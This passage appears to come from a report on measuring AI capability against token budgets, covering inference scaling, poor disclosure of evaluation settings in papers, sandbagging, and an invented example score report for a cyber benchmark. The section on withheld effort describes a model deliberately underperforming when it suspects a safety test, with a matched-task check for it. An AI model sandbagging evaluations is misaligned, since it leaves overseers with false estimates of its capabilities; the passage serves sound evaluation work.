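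Extra tokens also replace training better on some tasks than on others. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much training compute. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model generally made better use of extra tokens on harder benchmarks, so a small model may struggle to catch up on the tasks that matter most for safety. But much of the evidence comes from question-answering tests, and AISI's agent results suggest that gains may level off much later on long cyber tasks.

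The evidence on Ord's concern about training data is indirect. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data, which makes inference cheaper, and falling prices make long reasoning traces cheaper to produce. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the conditions for such a loop are in place, although it isn't possible to tell from public data whether companies are running one.

### What academic papers disclose

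Readers can't apply any of this if they don't know how researchers ran a model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated a language model. Among the papers whose full text they examined, only 18.4% gave the evaluation date. Among those on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2%.

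The tested models were also often weak for their time. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available on Epoch AI's capability index, a gap about a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model that the index covers, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report their methods carefully also tend to test better models.

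Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A policymaker who reads that AI fails at medical diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested a small model with reasoning switched off. The audit doesn't show that such conclusions are wrong, since a stronger model might fail too. To make such claims easier to check, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, and suggest that journals enforce it and funders require disclosure as a condition of grants.

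### When a model withholds effort

A larger compute budget helps only if the model uses it. A model may perform differently in a safety evaluation than under real conditions, a problem known as sandbagging. Even the lowest of the three loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the example of a model that may subtly underperform when someone instructs it to.

If a model holds back in this way during a safety evaluation, its scores may be too low at every budget. Its curve may even flatten early and look like a real limit, which would make forecasts based on it too low. An evaluator can check for this by describing some tasks as a safety test and closely matched ones as routine work, then comparing the scores. This comparison could miss a model that suspects a test in both cases, because it could hold back equally in both.

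OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging as a research category and offers two responses, which are to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would score without sandbagging. A developer with access to the weights could try fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. An evaluator who can only send prompts has fewer options and should allow a wider margin.

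### A complete score report

The following report is for an invented model and an invented cyber benchmark. The developer wants to know whether an attacker who can spend $100 per attempt would succeed at least half the time.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model B, version of 2 November, with safety refusals removed; highest effort setting |
| Test dates | 5 to 19 November |
| Benchmark | Version 1.2; 100 private tasks that take a person from 10 minutes to 20 hours |
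| Scaffold | Command line and Python; no internet access; summaries replace old turns after 130,000 tokens |
| Prompt and sampling | Published with the results; temperature 1; no adaptation to the test tasks |
| Attempts | 10 per task, all counted; different seeds |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt, including input, reasoning and output |
| Submissions and feedback | Unlimited submissions; the model learns whether each one is correct, as an attacker would |
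| Grading | Automatic check for a secret code; staff read 50 successful attempts and found no shortcuts |
| Failures at the full budget | 530 of 1,000 attempts: 518 ran out of tokens and 12 had software errors |
| Price | $0.50 per million tokens on average; about $15,000 in total |
| Check for withheld effort | 20 matched tasks described as a safety test (44%) and as routine work (46%); no clear difference |

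The scores below come from the same attempts, cut off at each budget. The margins are 95% intervals that account for random variation in both the choice of tasks and the model's answers.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success on the 20 longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 22% ± 6 | 50 | $1 | no successes |
| 10 million | 34% ± 7 | 67 | $4 | $500 |
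| 25 million | 42% ± 7 | 76 | $8 | $150 |
| 50 million | 47% ± 7 | 80 | $15 | $195 |

The example report concludes that 47% is a lower bound, because the success rate rose five points over the last doubling of the token budget, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. The attacker's $100 would buy 200 million tokens, four times the tested budget. At that budget, the success rate will be about 58% if the trend since 10 million tokens continues, or near 47% if the curve flattens immediately. The developer therefore can't rule out that the model has crossed the 50% threshold. The developer should apply the stronger safeguards now and run a random sample of the tasks at 200 million tokens to check the forecast.
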